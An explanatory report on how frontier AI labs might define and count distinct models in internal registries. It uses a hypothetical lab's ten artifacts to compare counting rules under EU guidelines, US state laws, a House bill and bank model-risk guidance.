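# What counts as a distinct model in a frontier AI lab's internal registry

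## What does a lab produce when it trains one model?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and code, read documents and carry out tasks on a computer. The lab has to keep a list of its models, called its internal registry or inventory. Each line in the list is an entry, the natural place to note where a model came from, which tests staff have run on it and who may use it.

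Keeping a registry is hard because nobody has settled what counts as one model. A single large training run produces hundreds or thousands of saved files. Staff then retrain some of these files, copy them, shrink them, combine them and use a few in products. A registry that lists only what the lab sells may omit a more capable unreleased version, while one that lists every file would be too long to read.

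No frontier lab appears to have published its internal registry, so outsiders have to infer the labs' practices from laws, safety policies, outside assessments, incident reports, and system cards (the long test reports that labs publish alongside a new model). Developers who publish their weights and training logs are the best guide to the mechanics, though they mostly work at a smaller scale and a closed lab may do some things differently.

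### From a training run to a working product

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model does what its developer wants. Anyone with the weights file, the right software and enough chips can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages that overlap in practice: data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a system, deployment and later updates.

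In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text and other material. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. Labs and lawmakers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it used, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The weights at the end of pretraining are the base model, which can continue a text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

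A lab saves checkpoints during training, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in enough detail to count the checkpoints. While pretraining the largest model, which has about 375 billion weights, the team saved a checkpoint roughly every 250 steps so that it could rewind if something went wrong. A step is one update of the weights, and the run had 450,000 of them, so the team saved about 1,800 checkpoints. To free disk space, it deleted older checkpoints and usually kept a milestone copy every 5,000 steps, or about 90 in all. It also rewound the run 40 times by more than one checkpoint interval. Each of these rewinds left a dead branch, a stretch of training that never entered the final model. The longest was more than 4,000 steps.

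The end of pretraining is not clear-cut, so anyone who wants to list "the base model" has to pick a point. The K2 Team averaged four late checkpoints and continued from the average instead of the last checkpoint, so everything later descends from weights that no training step produced. It then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) in "mid-training", which is the same prediction task with better-chosen material and longer documents. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers another open model, describes mid-training as part of building the base model.

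Post-training shapes the base model's skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training reinforces what succeeded. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to make five specialists from one checkpoint of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. It then merged the five sets of weights arithmetically into one. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained, and a last round of supervised fine-tuning filled the remaining gaps. So a lab can produce a new, broadly capable set of weights without a training run, and staff who add registry entries only when a training run finishes would miss it.

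Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A lab may also keep a helpful-only version, which follows instructions but never had that training, because refusals hide what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using such a version to test how well the model could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to separate strong models. Outside testers may get the version with safety training, the one without it, or both.

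Labs test a model throughout training. Anthropic takes what it calls snapshots of a model at various points in training and, unless it states otherwise, reports results from the final ones. The K2 Team gave two of its small models a short extra round of training to stop them falling into repetitive loops, then took some of their scores from the later checkpoints and the rest from earlier ones. The scores under each model's name therefore come from more than one set of weights.

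To serve a model, the lab loads the weights onto chips and answers requests. It usually then makes versions that take less compute to run. A quantised copy has the same weights at lower numerical precision, and the K2 Team published 23 of these for its six models. A distilled copy is a different, usually smaller model trained on the large one's outputs. Distillation can take very little data. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

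### Weights, products and running systems

In ordinary speech, "model" can mean three things that a registry has to keep apart. The first is a set of weights, which is a file. The second is a named product that the lab announces and sells. The third is a running system, which combines a set of weights with the system prompt (instructions the lab puts before every conversation), the tools the model may use, and safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws part of this distinction, calling OpenAI's GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

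A lab can release one set of weights under more than one name. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can buy Fable, which has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted customers with some of those blocks relaxed. Testers and customers could also correctly use the name Mythos 5.1 for different running systems, because Anthropic describes it as having "more permissive safeguards" in the card's summary and no safeguards in the account of its testing.

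One name can also refer to two sets of weights. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5, its classifiers could send a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, with a notice to the user. Anthropic mentions a fallback of this kind in the revision notes to Fable 5's system card.

A running system can change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt had capped the length of answers. The cap lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The changes did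 not affect the weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problems at first. Its staff and customers had been running different systems under the same name, and it promised afterwards that more staff would use the exact public build instead of the one for testing new features.

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each model ID, the string a programmer puts in a request, will point to one fixed set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and that any update to the weights will ship under a new ID. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word), and the company warns that updates to these can slightly alter behaviour.

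Developers don't agree on when a checkpoint should get its own name, even when they describe the same kind of training process. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes another developer's public base model through eight stages of post-training. It gives the name Rufus-Air only to the last checkpoint and names earlier ones after their stage, as in "Rufus-Air SFT". The base model's developer had already post-trained it into a product of its own, so two organisations now have differently named models from one pretraining run. The Instella-MoE developers published checkpoints from every major training stage, each under a separate name. The K2 Team counts six models and 380 checkpoints.

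### Ten artifacts from one lab

An artifact is anything that results from training and is saved or run, whether or not it has a registry entry. Suppose a lab called Alder has trained one large model and started on a successor. Alder now has ten artifacts.

| No. | Artifact | How Alder made it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoint 60% through pretraining | Automatic save during the main run | Nobody; it sits in storage |
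| 2 | Base model | Final weights of the main pretraining run | Post-training staff, as a starting point |
| 3 | Public assistant, "Alder 4" | Base model plus post-training, with safety training | The public, behind full safeguards |
| 4 | Helpful-only version | Base model plus post-training, without refusal training | Safety testers, now and then |
| 5 | "Alder 4 Trusted" | The public assistant's weights with fewer safeguards | Selected customers |
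| 6 | Quantised copy | The public assistant's weights at lower precision | The public at busy hours, still as "Alder 4" |
| 7 | Distilled copy, "Alder Mini" | A small new model that learned from the public assistant's outputs | The public |
| 8 | Team fine-tune | The public assistant's weights plus training on Alder's own code | One internal team |
| 9 | Research agent | A newer, unreleased post-training of the base model, with tools | Alder's researchers |
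| 10 | Abandoned successor | A second, larger pretraining run that Alder stopped | Nobody; Alder kept the weights |

Most of these have counterparts in published work by Anthropic and the K2 Team. The research agent and the abandoned successor are harder to match from public documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

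How many models does Alder have? It depends entirely on the rule.

| Rule: one entry for each... | Entries | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| product name on sale | 3 | Six artifacts have no entry, including the research agent and the abandoned successor |
| pretraining run | 2 | Eight artifacts share an entry; the distilled copy belongs to neither run |
| set of weights, ignoring precision | 8 | The public assistant, the selected-customer service and the quantised copy share an entry |
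| exact file of weights | 9 | The public assistant and the selected-customer service share an entry |
| running system in regular use | 6 | Stored weights have no entry; the helpful-only version makes a seventh while testers run it |
| saved checkpoint | hundreds or more | The ten artifacts are a small part of the list |

Each way of counting suits some purposes and leaves out something that matters for others. Counting by product name is easy and matches what customers see, but Alder's researchers may be using a stronger model than any it sells. Counting by pretraining run keeps the list short and groups related models, but it puts the helpful-only version under the same entry as the public assistant, so a reader who finds a test result there cannot tell whether the tested model had learned to refuse. Counting exact files separates those two versions but still treats the public assistant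 and the selected-customer service as one model, although customers of the service can get help that the public assistant would block. Counting running systems separates the service from the public assistant but leaves out the successor's weights, which someone could load onto chips next week.

The count would be much higher if it included every set of weights saved during training, not just those Alder kept. If Alder saved checkpoints as often as the K2 Team did, its main run alone would have produced well over a thousand, and the checkpoint at 60% would be nearly identical to many saved around the same time. It is on the list of ten only because Alder happened to keep it.

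### What registry software does, and what governments want

Teams that run ordinary machine-learning software, such as a bank's fraud detector, already have tools for tracking models. In MLflow, a typical open-source package, each registered model has a unique name and numbered versions, starting from 1. Staff can attach an alias such as "champion" to the version that should handle live traffic, and move it to another version later. They can also tag a version as pending or approved. The registry links each version to the training run that produced it, which gives its lineage, the record of the weights and data it came from. Earlier MLflow documentation used fixed stages, such as Staging, Production and Archived, instead of free tags.

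MLflow leaves people to decide which models to register and under what names. A model enters the registry only when somebody registers it, either while saving it or in a separate step afterwards, so a set of weights can exist for months without an entry. Alder's staff could register the team fine-tune as version 2 of the public assistant or as version 1 of a new model, and MLflow would accept either. The choice matters little for a fraud detector, but for the ten artifacts it determines whether a reader sees one model or several.

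A government registry is different from a lab's internal one. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that national governments keep a central database of frontier models, to which developers would report before public deployment. They wanted the threshold for inclusion set just above the most capable models of the day, so that the list would not fill up with thousands of low-risk ones. Developers could group models into families and maintain information only for the most capable in each measurable respect, such as size, and would check their entries twice a year. The fields would include training compute, number of parameters (weights), the type and origin of training data, security measures and test results. McKernon and colleagues kept the requirements light because detailed reports would burden developers and expose trade secrets. The registries that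 existed in 2024 required even less. China's required basic data such as the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment, within ten days of publication.

Under that proposal, Alder might file one family, listed with the public assistant's figures. The checkpoint, the research agent and the abandoned successor would never reach the government's list, since Alder has not deployed any of them publicly. An internal registry has to cover these models too, from the moment their weights exist. It can also hold information a company would not hand over, such as the location of every copy. Public filings can contain little detail even for a flagship. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a filing for the European Union, identifies the model by a versioned name and the date it went on the EU market, and enters "Not applicable" under model dependencies.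 An official could not tell from those fields how many snapshots or internal variants the company holds.

### Who reads an internal registry

Without a published registry to go by, we have to infer what its readers need from their jobs. Security staff, who protect files, should worry about Alder's helpful-only version and abandoned successor at least as much as the public assistant, because classifiers run on the lab's servers and aren't included in a stolen copy of the weights. Security staff need to know where every copy is and who can reach it, including copies nobody has opened for a year. Evaluators need to tie each result to the exact weights and safeguards behind it. Anthropic's testers use Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public will encounter, and they mark each result with the one they used.

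A board of directors has less time and needs to know what the company's most capable system is, whether anyone is using it, and whether it passed its tests. A list of 1,800 checkpoints does not help the board, and a list of three products may mislead it, since Alder's most capable system is probably the research agent or the successor.

Regulators usually start with a product name or an incident and have to find the right registry entry and the person responsible for it. McKernon and colleagues suggested linking a government registry to a database of incidents so that officials could trace each incident to a model. At Alder, an official who started from the name "Alder 4" would find two files of weights, the full-precision original and the quantised copy, and would need the server logs to determine which one had produced a given response.

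## How do laws decide what is one model?

The European Commission treats everything a company such as Alder makes from one large pretraining run as one model. Laws in California and New York, and a bill in Congress, mostly avoid counting models. They set a threshold of training compute and require a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model. None of these texts specifies how a lab should organise its internal registry, but labs have to file under them, and the staff who do the filing will want entries that match the legal categories.

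### One pretraining run, one model

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market under their own name. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or security, and keep those models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

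Some obligations for general-purpose AI models last for a model's whole lifecycle, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define when that lifecycle starts and what it includes. It begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", which a footnote describes as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow. Anything that the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release.

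Developers build models in repeated, interlinked steps and may distil, quantise and merge weights along the way, which makes it hard to draw a line around one model. The Commission chose a broad reading for this practical reason, without claiming that the versions behave alike.

At Alder, the base model, the public assistant, the helpful-only version, the team fine-tune and the research agent are therefore all one model. If Alder post-trained the same base again next year and sold the result as "Alder 5", it would still be the same model. The guidelines don't limit how much further training Alder can do, so it could use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining without starting a second model. It would keep one set of technical documents for the whole group and update them as the model changed. It would also have to assess systemic risk continuously, with fuller checks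 at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Because the lifecycle starts with the run, a model can exist for legal purposes before it has any useful weights. A provider should estimate its total training compute before the run begins. If the estimate passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, with the figure to two significant digits and an account of how it got there. Any method will do if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For a large language model of the dense kind, in which every weight takes part in every calculation, the European Commission offers a shortcut:

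C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. One of the worked examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If Alder's main model has 500 billion weights and was pretrained on 50 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³), or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifteen times the EU threshold.

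A provider must also count fine-tuning, the compute used to generate private synthetic training data (including discarded samples), and the training behind every set of weights in a merge. For a merge like the K2 Team's, the total would include the training of all five specialists. Tests and failed experiments do not count. A provider that starts below the threshold must keep tracking its total. If pretraining took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10²⁴, the combined 1.1 × 10²⁵ would exceed the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

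### How firm the Commission's reading is

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A lab that disagrees with the lifecycle rule would probably have to win that argument in court.

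The Commission may also amend or withdraw the text. It consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and showed member states a later draft on 30 June. The consultation draft set a lower compute threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. The Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP after deciding that several of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

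Compute is only an indicator at this lower level. The model must also generate language, or make images or video from text, and the Commission can still exclude a model that performs only a narrow set of tasks. A chess program would fall outside the legal definition even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. A lab might still want such a program in its registry, which is one reason not to use that definition to decide what gets an entry.

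### When somebody else changes the model

The lifecycle rule covers only the original provider and anyone working for it. Under the European Commission's test for outside companies, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative sign is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it documents what it changed and the data it used. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is presumed to be too.

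For Alder's model, a third is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than an ordinary fine-tuning job needs. Some outsiders will not know or be able to estimate how much compute the original took. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, they use a third of 10²⁵ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Alder's secrecy about its training could therefore lower an outsider's threshold by a factor of fifteen.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. It acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test in 2025 and called the criterion forward-looking. The Rufus-Air developers, who started from another organisation's base model, would become the provider of the modified model in the EU only if their post-training used more than a third of the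 compute used to train the original model, or changed the model significantly in some other way.

Who does the training therefore matters more than the training itself. If an outside company ran a training job of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Alder's weights, it would probably become the provider of a modified model, whereas if Alder ran the same job, there would still be one model. Customers often fine-tune a closed model through the developer's servers without receiving the weights, which makes it less clear who modified the model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may help to decide this. On that view, thousands of customer versions on Alder's servers could all belong to Alder's single model.

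### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion covers much of what a lab keeps, but less than it might seem to, because the Commission uses its own broad definition of "model" when applying it.

The better reading is that Alder's research agent, which its staff use and nobody outside can buy, is part of a model already on the market, so Alder's risk assessment should cover it. The agent comes from the same pretraining run as the public assistant, which Alder already sells, and the European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, market availability and use. The Commission's lifecycle paragraphs do not discuss this exact case, and a lab could argue that the agent, considered alone, is a research model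 and falls outside the Act. The Commission also lists some internal uses that count as placing a model on the market, such as processes essential to a service for third parties.

The abandoned successor is a separate model because it has its own pretraining run. The exclusion probably applies as long as the model stays in storage or in research. Yet the Commission expects a company to notify it, sometimes before training ends, if the company is training a systemic-risk model that it intends to sell. Alder may therefore have had to notify the Commission about a model that it later abandoned.

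### The American approach: a report at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher compute threshold than the EU does. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations would fall in the EU's systemic-risk class but outside California's law.

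The law applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, but most of the requirements apply at release. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, but giving it to testers mainly for evaluation does not count. A separate reporting duty covers internal use.

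California's law doesn't define "new" or "substantially modified". A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a change is big enough to need a report. Alder would write and follow its own rule. It could reasonably set the threshold at a jump in test scores, while another lab could reasonably set it at a new major version number.

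New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, originally had two definitions of a frontier model. One covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The other covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Alder Mini could have qualified under the distillation clause even though its own training was far too small for the main one. In March 2026, before the act's start date of 1 January 2027, New York amended it to bring its definitions close to California's, which have no equivalent clause. The amendment appears to have removed the distillation clause. If so, a distilled model now has to reach the compute threshold itself to count as a frontier model.

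Illinois lawmakers have also passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congress has been considering a national law that could displace the states' reporting rules.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. The bill copies much of California's structure, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the report at release. It also defines "substantial modification", which California left undefined.

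The bill defines a substantial modification as a change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that is significant enough that the model needs an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. Alder would therefore have to publish a report if it put the public assistant's weights online, even if the weights had not changed. But if Alder retrained the assistant and served the result in exactly the same way, it would not clearly have made a substantial modification. It might have deployed a "new" model, but the bill does not define that word.

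The bill's compute count also uses the phrase, covering fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. There it can only sensibly mean extra training. California's law avoids the clash by using "material modifications" in its compute count. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, and could use them to resolve the inconsistency.

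The bill also creates a federal register of developers. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The statement does not have to name any models. A company counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. One supporter, in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". That may be a sensible way to spare small companies, but the register would show which labs train frontier models without showing how many each has.

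The emergency powers in the U.S. House of Representatives bill cover families of models. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning, quantising, pruning (removing some of the weights) or merging. It also covers any model that a developer builds after receiving the order and trains in substantial part on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

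To obey such an order, a lab would need a record of lineage that shows every descendant of the model the Secretary named. The rule covers only descendants. Alder made the helpful-only version and the research agent from the base model, not from the public assistant, so an order that named only the public assistant would miss both, although they may be more dangerous. The Secretary could name the base model instead, or amend the order later, but would first have to know that the base model exists.

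The bill's future is uncertain, so its definitions may well change. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was referred on 23 July. As introduced, it would stop states from enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, after Democrats won control of both chambers, Trahan released an outline that would keep stronger state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its reporter found no new bill text a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her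 changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again.

### The ten artifacts under each rule

The table applies the rules to Alder's ten artifacts. It assumes that Alder sells its products in the EU and California, that training Alder Mini took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Alder stopped training the successor after 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column assumes that an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act bill names only the public assistant's weights. New York's amended act should give much the same results as California's.

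| Artifact | Commission guidelines | Public report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act bill | Order against the public assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 60% through pretraining | Part of the Alder 4 model | No; at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP it is below the threshold | Does not reach it |
| Base model | Part of the Alder 4 model | No, unless Alder deploys it | Does not reach it |
| Public assistant | Part of the Alder 4 model, on the market | Yes, as a new model | Applies |
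| Helpful-only version | Part of the Alder 4 model | No; testers' access is not deployment | Does not reach it |
| Alder 4 Trusted | Part of the Alder 4 model | SB 53: depends on Alder's own criteria. Bill: yes, if weaker safeguards call for a new risk assessment | Applies; same weights |
| Quantised copy | Part of the Alder 4 model | Probably not | Applies |
| Alder Mini | Probably part of the Alder 4 model | No; below the threshold | Applies only if Alder builds it after the order |
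| Team fine-tune | Part of the Alder 4 model | No; only staff use it | Applies |
| Research agent | Part of the Alder 4 model, on the better reading | No; only staff use it | Does not reach it |
| Abandoned successor | Separate model, probably outside the Act | No; over the threshold but never deployed | Does not reach it |

Alder Mini is the least certain entry in the Commission's column. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries unclear, which suggests that a distilled copy counts as the same model as its parent. But Alder trained Mini as a new set of weights, and if that training amounted to a large pretraining run, Mini would have its own lifecycle.

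California law also gives an odd result for the checkpoint. Alder became a frontier developer when it started the main run, but the weights it had saved by the 60% mark were not a frontier model. The run would cross the threshold about two-thirds of the way through, roughly 120 checkpoints later if Alder saved as often as the K2 Team did.

### What a broad definition protects and what it hides

Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, every round of training adds to the same compute total, even if the model gets a new name. If each fine-tuned version counted as a new model, Alder could add a little training to the base model and argue that "Alder 4.5" was a new model with a tiny compute total and few duties. California's compute count also works against this.

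Incentives of this kind can arise wherever a rule applies to one named system. Broadband Breakfast describes a separate House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and, when the operator offers it to others, it earned at least $500 million the year before. If Alder could treat the public assistant and Alder 4 Trusted as two systems, each might fall below the revenue threshold even if their combined revenue exceeded it. Whether Alder could do so would depend largely on how the final text defined a system.

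The broad reading also protects weights that the public never sees. The duty to keep a systemic-risk model secure applies throughout its lifecycle, so it should cover the helpful-only version in Alder's storage as well as the assistant on Alder's servers. The broad reading also spares Alder from writing a separate set of technical documents for each of 1,800 checkpoints, which would benefit nobody.

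The Commission's definition amounts to counting by pretraining run, which makes it harder to know what a lab has. A list based on that definition would put Alder's helpful-only version and research agent under the same entry as the public assistant. The problem gets worse if a lab keeps using one pretraining run for years, because the same name would come to cover systems of very different ability.

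The Commission's explanation for the one-third rule suggests why it accepted this. It reasoned that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a large outside modification will change a model's systemic risk, so the outsider should take on the duties. The original provider can assess its own changes and is already responsible for them. So the guidelines are mainly about who is responsible for a model, and grouping ten artifacts under two headings does little harm for that purpose. An internal registry has to show which artifacts exist and where they are, and the two headings don't record that. A lab could record the Commission's "model" as a field shared by many entries and still give the helpful-only version its own entry.

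The American trigger, a report at release, covers changes that leave the weights alone, such as publishing them or removing a safeguard. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing that a release is new or substantially modified. A lab gains nothing in the EU by renaming an old model, but in the United States it might avoid a report by giving a new model an old name. If Alder replaced the weights behind the public assistant and kept the name, price and features, outsiders would have little reason to ask for a report. Anthropic's promise that each model ID will always point to the same weights would make such a swap visible to programmers who use its models, but this is company policy, which neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act bill requires.

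## When does a changed model need its own test?

A lab can also count a variant as a separate model when staff can no longer rely on the old version's test results. Under this rule, a new name doesn't matter, and extra training matters only if it could change the results. A new system prompt may matter too, as Anthropic's cap on the length of Claude Code's answers did.

American bank supervisors included a rule of this kind in guidance they first issued in 2011, but left it out when they revised the guidance in April 2026. Frontier labs have their own rules about when a changed model needs a fresh assessment, and most leave more to the company's judgement.

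### The rule for banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value assets and work out how much capital to hold against losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. Its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as "a quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be expert opinion, but the output has to be quantitative. A complicated spreadsheet could meet that definition, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that answers in prose does.

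The letter asks banks to keep an inventory of models that are in use, under development for use, or recently retired. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017 with small changes. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lets each line of business keep its own list but says one specific party should maintain an inventory for the whole firm. "Any variation of a model that warrants a separate validation," the guidance says, should be listed as a separate model and cross-referenced to the other variations.

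Validation means checking that a model works as expected for its intended use. The people who do it generally did not build the model and have no stake in the outcome. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to validate any redeveloped model, and any material change in a model's structure or technique, before putting it into use. They were also to check that any use beyond the model's original scope was valid.

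Suppose a bank has a formula that predicts which credit-card customers will default. If it recalibrates the formula on last year's data, an independent reviewer should check the change, but the bank could reasonably keep one registry entry. If it applies the unchanged formula to small-business loans, the old validation is of little use because it covered only cardholders. The bank then needs a separate validation and therefore a second entry, even though both entries describe the same formula. Alder's public assistant and Alder 4 Trusted, which share a weights file, are in much the same position.

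The FDIC suggests that each entry include the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the other models it relies on, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validations. It also suggests recording how long the bank expects the model to remain valid, so a validation can go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model. A bank's loan-default model has one use, and the bank can compare its forecasts with what borrowers did. Nobody can list everything Alder's customers will do with the public assistant. Alder would instead have to ask whether its old test results still cover particular dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, and the answer could differ by danger.

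### What supervisors changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) adds the word "complex" to the definition of a model. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems.

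Under the new guidance, a bank should match its oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank might measure it by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the model does and how important that is, so a model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement is generally considered riskier than one that does not. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

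The 2011 guidance said that banks should maintain a model inventory. The agencies now describe an inventory only as "common industry practice" for models in development or in use. They dropped the line on recently retired models, the rule on variations, and the instruction that internal auditors assess whether the inventory is complete. Banks may still do all of this, but the guidance no longer advises against putting several variations under one entry, provided that the entry holds enough information to understand the risks.

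Advisers to banks expected model inventories to shrink. In *From compliance to value* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm KPMG described the narrower definition and the exclusion of generative AI as "allowing for aggressive inventory de-scoping", but warned banks to make sure that other controls cover whatever they remove. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), thought the new definition appeared intended to reduce the number of systems covered. Boyadjiev, Pleune and Kong were more cautious in *The Model Has Changed*. They advised banks to revisit their inventories but expected those with over $30 billion in assets, the group for which the guidance is most relevant, to fine-tune their practices rather than overhaul them.

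These forecasts come from firms that sell advice on the change, and KPMG lists "inventory rationalization" among its services. Still, the incentive they describe is real, because a bank that must validate every entry saves money by having fewer entries. KPMG reports that the managers who run these programmes have had growing inventories and flat budgets for years, and that colleagues often see them as a bottleneck.

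Bank regulators soon began to supervise generative AI. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". The framework sets no new requirements for banks.

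The OCC's framework addresses the problem that SR 26-2 left aside. The law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the OCC recognises a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications. An agent's risk can also change a great deal when a bank gives it new permissions, even if the underlying model stays the same. For example, Steptoe notes that an agent that can start customer transactions may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

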